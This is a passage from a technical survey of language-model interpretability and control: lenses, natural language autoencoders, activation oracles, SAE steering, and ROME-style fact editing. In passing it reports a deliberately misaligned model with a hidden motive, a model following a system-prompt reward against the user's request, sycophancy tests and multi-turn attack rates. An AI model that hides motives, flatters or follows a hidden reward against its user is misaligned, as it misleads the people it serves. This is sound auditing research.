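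On 50 factual prompts with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the middle step took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the model computed the new answer from the new animal, rather than the "ant" vector simply containing some of the answer "6".

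About 25 lens vectors are meaningfully active at a time, and together they never explain more than 10% of an activation's variance. To test how much this share matters, the researchers built probes for the middle steps without using the lens, then split each probe into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part explained only 10–15% of a probe's variance, but swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers also held the relevant lens readings at their normal values.

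The paper compares this small part of the activations to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The best evidence for the comparison is that one swap can affect many tasks. Replacing "France" with "China" changes the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such tasks with countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, rising to 101 at double strength. The researchers take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and none of these experiments tests for it.

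Other behaviour barely depends on the lens vectors. Researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" was about as visible in the lens during both tasks. A word's appearance in the lens, like a successful probe, therefore doesn't show that the model is using the information for the task at hand, and researchers have to swap or remove the word's vector to test that.

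The Jacobian lens takes less compute than an SAE and needs no labels. It also has a vector for every token, whereas an SAE may never learn a feature for a rare concept. But the lens can only name things that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by deriving a direction from each candidate phrase and ranking the phrases by how well they match the activation. The lens also doesn't show how the words in a list, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", are related. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and some later ones make no sense.

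### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It works like an SAE with a paragraph of text in the middle instead of a list of feature strengths:

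1. Take an activation h from the model under study, usually about two-thirds of the way through, and scale it to length one.
2. Insert it into a prompt for a copy of the model called the verbalizer, in place of one token's vector. The verbalizer writes a description.
3. Give only the description to another copy, the reconstructor, which outputs an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Calculate the error, |h − ĥ|². Train the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer favour descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

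Untrained copies write nonsense when given an activation this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each activation. This training explained 30–40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised that to 60–80%.

One of their examples is a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude Opus 4.6 has written anything, the description already mentions a rabbit. To test this, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words in the description, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation changed the rhyme about half the time.

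That edit might simply have encouraged Claude to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem because its edit didn't mention any particular number to output. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steering with the difference made odd numbers much more common.

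### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The description of the couplet also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Training doesn't necessarily remove such inventions, because the error measures only whether the reconstructor recovers the activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly.

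For example, the verbalizer might write "this text quotes the royal annals" about every passage on Korean history, whether or not the passage quoted them. The reconstructor would learn that this sentence means Korean history, and the reconstruction error would be small. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar mistake, in which a description named a particular set of Korean records that the passage never mentioned.

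A verbalizer can also go unrewarded for giving true information. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of them. But left and right average to zero, just as all four do, so the best single guess still has an expected squared error of 2, and the verbalizer gets no extra reward for including the word.

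Lek and colleagues also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models. One test asked another language model to pick the passage's true continuation from ten options using only the description, so guessing would score 10%. A separate test checked each claim in the description against the passage:

| Model | Continuation identified | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
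| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The descriptions were very informative, but their details were mostly unreliable. The second column may overstate the problem, since a correct claim about what the model plans to write next could count as unsupported if the passage doesn't imply it. But claims about the passage are easy to check against the text, and nobody has a similar reference for checking claims about what the model plans or suspects.

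More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their rate stayed roughly flat, while Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims and bad writing both increased as reconstruction improved. The two groups used different models and tests, so it isn't clear which pattern is more typical. Lek and colleagues slowed the increase by training the reconstructor to use the description to remove noise from an activation. This method can reward descriptions that give only partial information, such as "horizontal".

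Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that reconstruction and usefulness conflicted in Qwen3-8B. Descriptions got better early in training at revealing the historical period of a book or a method for solving a maths problem, then got worse while reconstruction continued to improve. They reduced false claims by having a language model reward true claims and penalise false ones during the last 50 training steps. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. The method can only correct claims that are checkable against the text, so it may do little for the claims about a model's thinking that researchers care about most.

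### Reading an NLA

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends looking for themes rather than relying on single claims, then confirming those themes by other means. As some evidence for this advice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a passage's general subject were true more often than statements about names or quotations, and that claims repeated over several nearby tokens were true more often than claims that appeared once. Repetition is only a clue, because a verbalizer with a habit like the one about royal annals would make the same mistake at every token.

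The reconstructor provides a weaker check. On average, deleting a true claim from a description raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to tell whether a particular claim was true. An experiment that doesn't depend on the NLA, such as changing the prompt or patching an activation, is a better test.

NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing a 10,000-token conversation at one layer takes about 5 million tokens. Training one for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, not counting the initial training on summaries. Bazzani and Mossing tried describing the average activation over a window of tokens. This made a secret word harder to find, because the descriptions mentioned it mostly at one point in the conversation. Signs that a model internally represented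 a passage as made up became easier to find, until the window grew longer than the passage.

An NLA can describe a specific situation or a relation between ideas, while an SAE returns a list of features that someone still has to interpret. An NLA might also pick up information that the model doesn't store as directions. In an auditing exercise with a deliberately misaligned model, NLAs helped uncover a hidden motive that SAEs missed. There is also evidence that NLAs bring out knowledge a model can't easily report. Qwen3-8B was usually better at guessing a writer's age group, native language or historical period from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the writing itself.

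But an NLA can't show which part of an activation led to a given sentence, or how the model computed it. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain. An SAE is less able to add information, because it only multiplies the activation by fixed vectors and applies a simple threshold.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about activations, such as "Is this sentiment positive?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples were questions about instructions in the system prompt, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the activations. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took only 10 GPU-hours.

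The oracle is a copy of the original model with some extra trained weights. Its prompt contains a placeholder for each activation v, and after the second layer the researchers add v to the placeholder's own vector h, scaled to the same length:

h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals, a version of the logit lens. Its main advantage over an SAE is that a researcher can ask for the secret directly instead of searching thousands of features for it. Its disadvantage is that it was never trained to answer "I don't know", so it often guesses.

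The question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can make up a plausible reply. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that it is better evidence when a verbalizer mentions Russian without being asked.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, found that about half of an oracle's answers about a model's reasoning were vague. They also worried about text inversion, in which the oracle works out the nearby words from the activations and answers from those. To test for this, they gave a model maths problems in two versions, one complete and one missing a fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They then tested the oracle on activations from identical phrases that the model had written for both versions, like "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same verdict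 on both versions in 53 of 54 cases and never correctly identified what was missing.

Some poor results come from how researchers score the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that oracles based on Qwen often answered "No" whatever the question. On one test for sycophancy, the answers were right only half the time. Yet the gap between the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No" distinguished the cases fairly well, at 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better training questions and activations from several layers made the answers more specific, though the oracles still often invented details.

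An oracle's failure to report a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that miss particular concepts even when they are present in the activations. *Activation Oracles Significantly Underperform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that an oracle built from a model with an unusual behaviour rarely identified that behaviour. This matters because a developer may not have an earlier, unaffected copy of the model from which to build the oracle.

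Asking the oracle the same question several times helps filter out random guesses. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. It was right in 94.3% of the cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed, but those were only 19.4% of all cases. Repetition won't catch an error that the oracle makes consistently. In Jakkli and colleagues' arithmetic test, for example, the oracle kept predicting 10 and 12 whatever the problem was.

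A researcher can test whether the oracle's answers depend on the activations by asking the same question without them, and by giving only the text to an ordinary copy of the model. Jakkli and colleagues did both with Chinese models that avoid politically sensitive subjects. On some questions about Falun Gong and Tiananmen Square, the oracle revealed more without the activations than with them.

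## Steering a model by changing a feature as it runs

Once a researcher has a direction, whether from labelled examples or from an SAE, they can use it to change what the model writes. Steering means adding, removing or fixing the strength of a direction while the model runs. The weights stay the same, so the effect ends when the researcher stops. (Steering during training is different, because it does affect the weights.)

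### Adding and clamping

The simpler operation adds a multiple of the direction w, scaled to length one, to the activation h:

h′ = h + αw

This works with any direction. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one pushes against it.

The other operation, clamping, needs an SAE. The researcher encodes h as a list of feature strengths, changes the chosen feature's strength from a to a fixed value s, and decodes the list to get a new reconstruction, ĥₛ. They then add back the error, which is the part of h that the SAE failed to reconstruct:

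h′ = ĥₛ + (h − ĥ)

The two reconstructions differ only in the chosen feature, so everything else cancels:

h′ = h + (s − a)w

So clamping is also a kind of addition, but the amount added depends on how active the feature already is. Suppose a feature has strength 3 on one token and 0 on the next. Adding 8 gives 11 and 8, while clamping at 8 gives 8 on both. Since an SAE feature is off on most tokens, adding a value and clamping at that value usually do the same thing. Clamping at 0 is the same as ablation.

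### How large a push is

Suppose the residual stream vector at some token has length 50, and the feature's usual maximum is 4. The feature is off, and its direction is perpendicular to the vector:

| Clamped at | Multiple of the maximum | Length added, relative to the vector | Turn in the vector's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 16% | 9° |
| 40 | 10 | 80% | 39° |
| 400 | 100 | 800% | 83° |

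Each part of the next layer rescales the vector before using it, so a large addition also shrinks everything else in the vector. An addition of 40 reduces the original content to 78% of its usual size, and an addition of 400 reduces it to 12%, which leaves the model little to use except the feature.

These lengths are made up, but Templeton and colleagues tried these multiples on Claude 3 Sonnet. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge. At around 100 times the maximum, features typically made the model produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated endlessly. In May 2024 Anthropic opened Golden Gate Claude, a version steered with the bridge feature, to the public for 24 hours. It brought the bridge into conversations about almost anything.

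Steering a model requires setting features far beyond their natural range, which is a little odd. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because related features are normally active together, and they were changing only one.

Some of their other results are more informative than the bridge example because steering changed how the model handled a task as well as its choice of subject. With the feature for code errors set to three times its maximum, Claude made up an error message for correct code. At minus five times the maximum, it ignored a real bug and gave the output the code would have produced without it. Setting a feature for addition to five times its maximum made Claude say that a function multiplying 1 by 2 was adding them, and answer 3. These are examples the researchers selected, so they don't show how often steering works.

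### Choosing the feature, layer and tokens

A feature with an accurate label may still have little effect on the output, so researchers usually collect candidates and test them. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) wanted to make Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, refuse dangerous requests more often. They asked it how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 were active on at least two tokens. They clamped each candidate's activation at 12, counted refusals on 250 other prompts, and kept the feature that raised refusals most consistently.

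Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, looked for features linked to personality traits by comparing pairs of passages that differ only in the trait, such as extraverted and introverted behaviour in the same situation. They kept features that were active much more often in one side of the pairs than the other. They then steered with each feature at a range of positive and negative strengths, and dropped any whose effect didn't change steadily with strength. They report more stable control than with a difference of means, which they consider more sensitive to noise in the examples.

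The best layer to steer is not settled. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried SAEs from all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and got the best results from the middle ones. Steering early layers tended to make the model behave chaotically, and steering late ones had little effect. They judged this from examples and did not measure it systematically. Their result also fits poorly with the earlier finding that output scores are highest in the last third of a model. Trying several layers is safer than relying on either result.

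Templeton and colleagues steered every token, including those in the user's question. This could change how the model interprets the question as well as how it answers. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) suggests that steering only the reply might give cleaner results. O'Brien and colleagues propose steering only some conversations, using a classifier to pick out borderline prompts so that ordinary users get the unmodified model.

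Strength is also hard to compare between papers. Templeton and colleagues give it as a multiple of a feature's maximum activation, whereas O'Brien and colleagues give the clamped value itself. A multiple can be misleading if the maximum is unrepresentative. Ronge and colleagues found a feature for money and finance whose listed maximum, 156, occurred only on the marker that opens every text, so ten times that maximum would be far too strong for ordinary words.

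### Strength curves

To choose a strength, a researcher runs the same prompts at many strengths, including zero, and plots the wanted effect, the fluency of the text, and the score on an unrelated test of ability. A strength is usable if it produces the wanted effect without lowering fluency or the test score much. Some features may have no usable strength.

It is better to compare methods by plotting the wanted effect against the model's ability to follow instructions, with a point for each strength. The units of strength then don't matter, and the better method is the one that produces more of the effect while preserving the same ability to follow instructions. The researcher should also choose the strength on one set of prompts and report results on another. Otherwise, the best of a dozen settings will look good partly by luck.

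O'Brien and colleagues' results show how quickly the cost can rise. They compared two clamped values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. Wild Guard and XSTest are collections of safe and unsafe prompts, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems:

| | Unchanged | System prompt | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
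|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused, Wild Guard | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused, XSTest | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Steering made the model refuse far more of Wild Guard's unsafe prompts than the system prompt did. But raising the feature from 10 to 12 increased those refusals by only about five points and lowered the model's MMLU score by 23 points, to not far above the 25% it would get by guessing.

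The model got more benchmark questions wrong, including in harmless subjects such as mathematics, and it picked option C far more often than any other. O'Brien and colleagues checked the answers for refusals and found none, so refusals do not explain the lower score.

Turning up a feature for Western philosophy instead of refusal sometimes lowered the scores even more, and led the model to claim that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal also reduced its MMLU score, from 68.0% to 59.1%.

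These results come from fairly small SAEs. The one for Phi-3 Mini had 24,576 features and was attached to an early layer, the sixth. A narrower feature from a larger SAE, or a later layer, might do less harm, but nobody has shown this. A drop of ten points on general knowledge is a large loss for a safety measure that also refuses two in five safe requests.

### Anthropic's study of social bias

Anthropic's study had more favourable results, finding a range of strengths in which steering did little damage. The researchers took 29 features related to social bias and politics from the 34-million-feature SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. They steered each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20 and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU and on medical questions. Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply beyond that. To their surprise, the range was the same for all 29 features.

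Within this range, several features did roughly what their labels suggested. As the strength rose from −5 to 5, a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and one for left-wing ideologies decreased it by 47%. Two features, for neutrality and for considering multiple perspectives, reduced a standard benchmark's bias scores in all nine categories, which include age and disability. The neutrality feature may have slightly lowered accuracy on that benchmark, but the multiple-perspectives feature didn't. At a strength of 5, it cut the age bias score by 17% but overall bias by only about 3%.

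Other effects were harder to predict:

| Feature | Expected effect | Unexpected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness of gender bias | Gender bias score changed, but rose by 10% | Age bias score rose by 13% |
| Opposition to abortion | Anti-abortion answers rose by 50% | Anti-immigration answers rose by 21.6% |

The feature about immigration changed answers to questions about immigration by only 3.9%, while the abortion feature changed them much more. This isn't very surprising, since opinions on the two subjects often go together in what people write, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to change one opinion without changing the other. The gender result also shows that a feature's label may name the right subject without indicating which way the feature will push the answers.

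In a small comparison, Anthropic found that prompts about abortion and immigration had side effects about as large as those of steering, so the problem may not be specific to steering. The study used only multiple-choice questions, with ten sampled answers to each, so it could miss small effects and provides little evidence about ordinary conversation.

Ronge and colleagues object that a range where MMLU scores stay high proves little, since steering a feature that does nothing would also leave scores high. This is a fair criticism of the MMLU curve by itself, but Anthropic also measured bias and political answers within the range and found some large changes. Whether the range applies to other features remains doubtful, since the 29 tested are a tiny sample out of millions.

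### AxBench

Unlike these studies, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE steering with many other methods, using two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The researchers took 500 concepts for each of four layers from automatic labels of SAE features. They then gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make its answers include each concept.

Another language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

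Score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a model can't do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, used half the instructions to pick the best one for each concept, and scored it on the other half.

The benchmark has a separate test of how well each method detects a concept in text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

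| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on examples. Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 trains a single direction both to detect a concept and, when added to the model's activations, to make the model write the example answers.

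Each answer scores either 0 or at least 1, so the SAE average of 0.165 means that at most about 17% of steered answers scored above 0, compared with at least 45% of prompted answers.

Detection and steering performance were surprisingly weakly related. A logistic probe detected concepts almost exactly as well as the difference of means but steered less than half as well. One would expect this if the probe's direction also includes whatever helps cancel irrelevant differences, such as the length of a French passage. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the concept greatly improved their detection but slightly lowered their steering score.

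The average score for prompting rose from about 0.71 on the 2B model to 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE score stayed near 0.165 on both. These are only two models from one family, but models that follow instructions better are plausibly easier to prompt. Current models follow instructions far better than Gemma 2, so the advantage of prompting may well have grown.

### The replies to AxBench

Wu and colleagues thought the automatic labels were partly to blame. Many of these labels describe particular words and miss more abstract meanings, and a feature can't score well if the benchmark tests it on the wrong concept. Arad and colleagues had already raised SAE scores considerably by filtering out features with weak effects on the output.

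In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen went further and replaced the labels. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag their own posts with subjects such as "baseball". For each forum, they matched features with the tags of the posts that activated them, removed features with low output scores and kept the 50 best matches. They also changed several other parts of the test:

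| | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of concepts | Automatic feature labels | Tags that matched a feature well |
| Operation | Addition | Clamping, with the error kept |
| Strength | Best of 14 for each concept | Best of 20 for each feature |
| SAEs | Denser | About 10 features active per token |
| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |

On several forums, the SAE features then scored close to AxBench's figure for LoRA and far above its figure for SAEs. The claim in the paper's full title, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, is true of some baselines, such as the difference of means, but prompting still did better.

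The comparison with LoRA is also less impressive than it sounds, because Jørgensen and Hansen tested their method on new concepts but took LoRA's score from the original benchmark. The new concepts were easier, since prompting also scored higher on them, and LoRA presumably would have too. Someone would have to train LoRA on the new concepts to settle this.

Still, the result is good evidence that AxBench underestimated SAEs. The gap between steering and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so the features had the effects their new labels described. This held even without the filter for output scores, as the filter made only a modest difference. Jørgensen and Hansen set the strength separately for each feature and say that AxBench used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength for each concept, so the two tests probably differ less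 on this point than Jørgensen and Hansen suggest.

The main loss from steering, then, was in the quality of the rest of the answer. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" that is less useful in a finished product than in research.

Better labels may not be the answer, because Wang and colleagues found that interpretability is a poor guide to usefulness for steering. They ranked 90 SAEs, covering three models and five designs, once by how well a language model could explain their features and once by AxBench's steering score. The agreement between the rankings was 0.30, on a scale where 0 is none and 1 is perfect. This means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

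They then tried choosing features by how much each one changes the model's next prediction. If p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the k most likely tokens, they calculate

C = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ) / k

with and without the feature turned up, and prefer features for which C changes most in either direction. With k = 2, moving from probabilities of 50% and 25% to 90% and 5% changes C from 1.04 to 1.55. (Wang and colleagues describe a lower C as greater confidence, which is backwards in this example, but the method uses only the size of the change.)

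Features chosen this way steered 52.5% better on average than those chosen by output score. Some of that gain may arise because Wang and colleagues tested several groups of features and kept the best one for each SAE. Among the chosen features, interpretability was no longer linked to how well they steered. Someone who wants to control a model should therefore test features for their effects and not give too much weight to how neat their labels look.

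### How reliable is it?

An average score can hide a lot of variation between prompts and settings. Ronge and colleagues set out to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B and were successful with several features. A coffee feature at strength 2 changed the model's favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Others were much less predictable:

| Feature's label | Strength | Result |
|---|---|---|
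| Tennis | 1 | The favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis | 2 | Tennis |
| Effects of coffee on health | 5 | The favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 6 | Hot tea, then coffee |
| Effects of coffee on health | 8 | The grammar began to break down |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | 2, 5 and 10 | The example of a bird was an American robin |

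The coffins in the paper's title come from a feature labelled "references to coffee" that was also active on "coffin". When the researchers turned the feature down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to represent the letters "coff", so a developer who used it to stop a model discussing coffee would also have changed how the model talks about funerals.

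Ronge and colleagues conclude that steering is too fragile for safety-critical uses. They argue that a few easily found failures are enough to show this, which is reasonable for a safety measure. But the examples can't show how common such failures are, and they are weak evidence about the effect of small changes in strength. The model chose its words partly at random, and the paper gives one short answer per setting, with the random seed fixed. The switch from baseball to soccer could be an effect of the tennis feature, or a slight change in probabilities could have led to a different answer. Twenty answers at each strength would help distinguish these explanations.

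Either way, they are right in their main recommendation, which is to test a steered model on the tasks it will actually do, including ones unrelated to the feature. They compare steering to a new drug, which doctors can use without understanding all its effects on the body's chemistry as long as trials have established its benefits and side effects.

### When to steer instead of prompting

For most everyday purposes, a prompt is the better choice because it is easier to write and usually works better. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it also barely affected the model's general ability. If a prompt isn't enough and there are examples of the wanted behaviour, AxBench suggests trying LoRA or a direction trained for steering before an SAE feature.

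Steering is most clearly worthwhile for testing what a feature causes, which a prompt can't do. Some damage to the answer is acceptable in such a test.

Steering can also help when an SAE reveals a concept nobody had thought to put in a prompt. Templeton and colleagues compared seven SAE features that steered well with directions made from only one or two pairs of examples. The example-based directions were about as effective in two cases, and in the other five only the SAE feature worked. However, they had picked cases where the SAE succeeded, and they expected other methods to do as well or better with more examples.

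A third use is to maintain a behaviour that users try to talk the model out of. Steering blocked more of Wild Guard's single harmful prompts than a system prompt did, but it was no better against attacks spread over several messages, and it made the model worse at everything else. Steering may still make sense for the few conversations that a classifier flags, where a wrong refusal does less harm than a dangerous answer. It requires access to the model's activations, which users of a closed model have only if the developer or a hosting service provides it.

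## Editing the weights

Steering lasts only while someone keeps changing the activations, but an edit to the weights stays in the model file. It therefore affects every later run and every copy, and the edited model runs without special software. The edit also affects inputs the editor never considered, and the only sure way to undo it is to restore the old weights.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, often all of them, by training a finished model further on new examples. Model editing aims for a small change that alters only one fact or behaviour.

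### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME changes one matrix, W, in one MLP layer. W is the layer's second matrix, which turns the neuron values into the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream.

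Meng and colleagues treat W as a lookup table. The neuron values at the last token of "Space Needle" are a key, k, and the output Wk is the value stored under it, which carries what the layer knows about the Space Needle. (These keys and values have nothing to do with the ones in attention.) The edit takes three steps:

1. Find the key by running the model on "Space Needle" after 50 short pieces of random text and averaging the neuron values.
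2. Find a new value, v, by searching for a vector that makes the model say "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" about the same, so that it doesn't forget what kind of thing the Space Needle is.
3. Change W so that k gives v, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let Δ be the change to W, and let r = v − Wk be the difference between the new value and the old one. The output for any other key q changes by Δq, so the aim is to minimise

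|Δq₁|² + |Δq₂|² + |Δq₃|² + …, subject to Δk = r

Let C be the sum of qqᵀ over the other keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. A row d of Δ then adds dᵀCd to the total, and d·k has to equal the matching entry of r. At the minimum, the method of Lagrange multipliers requires Cd to be a multiple of k, so every row is a multiple of C⁻¹k. The constraint fixes the multiples:

Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

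This is a rank-one matrix, meaning a single column times a single row. For any key q, the edit adds the same vector r, scaled by (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k). This factor is 1 for k itself and usually smaller for keys that resemble k less. A ROME edit is therefore much like steering along r, except that the strength depends on the input and the addition is built into the weights.

A small example shows where the damage comes from. Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, so W initially maps every key to itself, and we change the value for key (1, 0) to (0, 2). Then r = (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2), and Δ has rows (−1, 0) and (2, 0). The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

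The key (1, 0) now gives (0, 2), as intended, and (0, 1) still gives (0, 1) because it is perpendicular to the edited key. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to give (0.6, 0.8), now gives (0, 2.0). It overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so it gets 0.6 of the change. If it stood for another landmark in Seattle, the edit would have shifted that landmark's stored location partway towards Paris.

### What ROME achieves

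To measure this kind of damage, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false facts with paraphrases and questions about similar subjects. An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. For similar subjects, the true answer should stay more probable. On GPT-2 XL, over 7,500 separate edits:

| | Edited fact | Paraphrases | Similar subjects still right |
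|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME did much less damage than fine-tuning to the model's answers about similar subjects. But its edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer when asked for Seattle's most famous landmark. The model also makes up details to fit the new fact. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine.

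### Finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose the layer to edit with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject's tokens so that the model lost the fact, then restored one activation at a time to see which ones brought the fact back. On average, MLP layers in the middle of the model mattered most at the subject's last token, and editing also worked best around there. This looked like good evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

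Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the layer where tracing locates an individual fact is also the best layer at which to edit it. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each at several layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in how well the edits worked. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised that to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit.

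Many facts seemed to be stored well outside the layers that people normally edit, but editing the usual layers still worked. At every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved an average of over 96% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability. One plausible reason is that all the layers add to the same residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer can outweigh the other layers' contributions.

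Hase and colleagues tried four other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped most in a version designed to resemble tracing, but even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. So a successful edit is weak evidence that a researcher has found where the model stores a fact, and it makes sense to choose a layer by trying several.

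### Thousands of edits

ROME changes one fact at a time and requires the new value to be exact. MEMIT, by the same research group, changes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It allows some error in the new values, and minimises that error plus the disturbance to the old facts.

This trade-off works badly when edits accumulate. In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) made 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3 8B and then tested all of them. Their own method, also called AlphaEdit, only allows changes that don't affect a sample of facts to be preserved. If the columns of a matrix K₀ are the keys of those facts, the change Δ must satisfy ΔK₀ = 0. They enforce this by multiplying the change by a matrix P, which removes the part that acts on those keys.

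The worked example shows how the three methods differ. Suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the only key in AlphaEdit's sample. I​gnoring a small penalty that AlphaEdit puts on large changes, the outputs are:

| Key | Before | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 2) |
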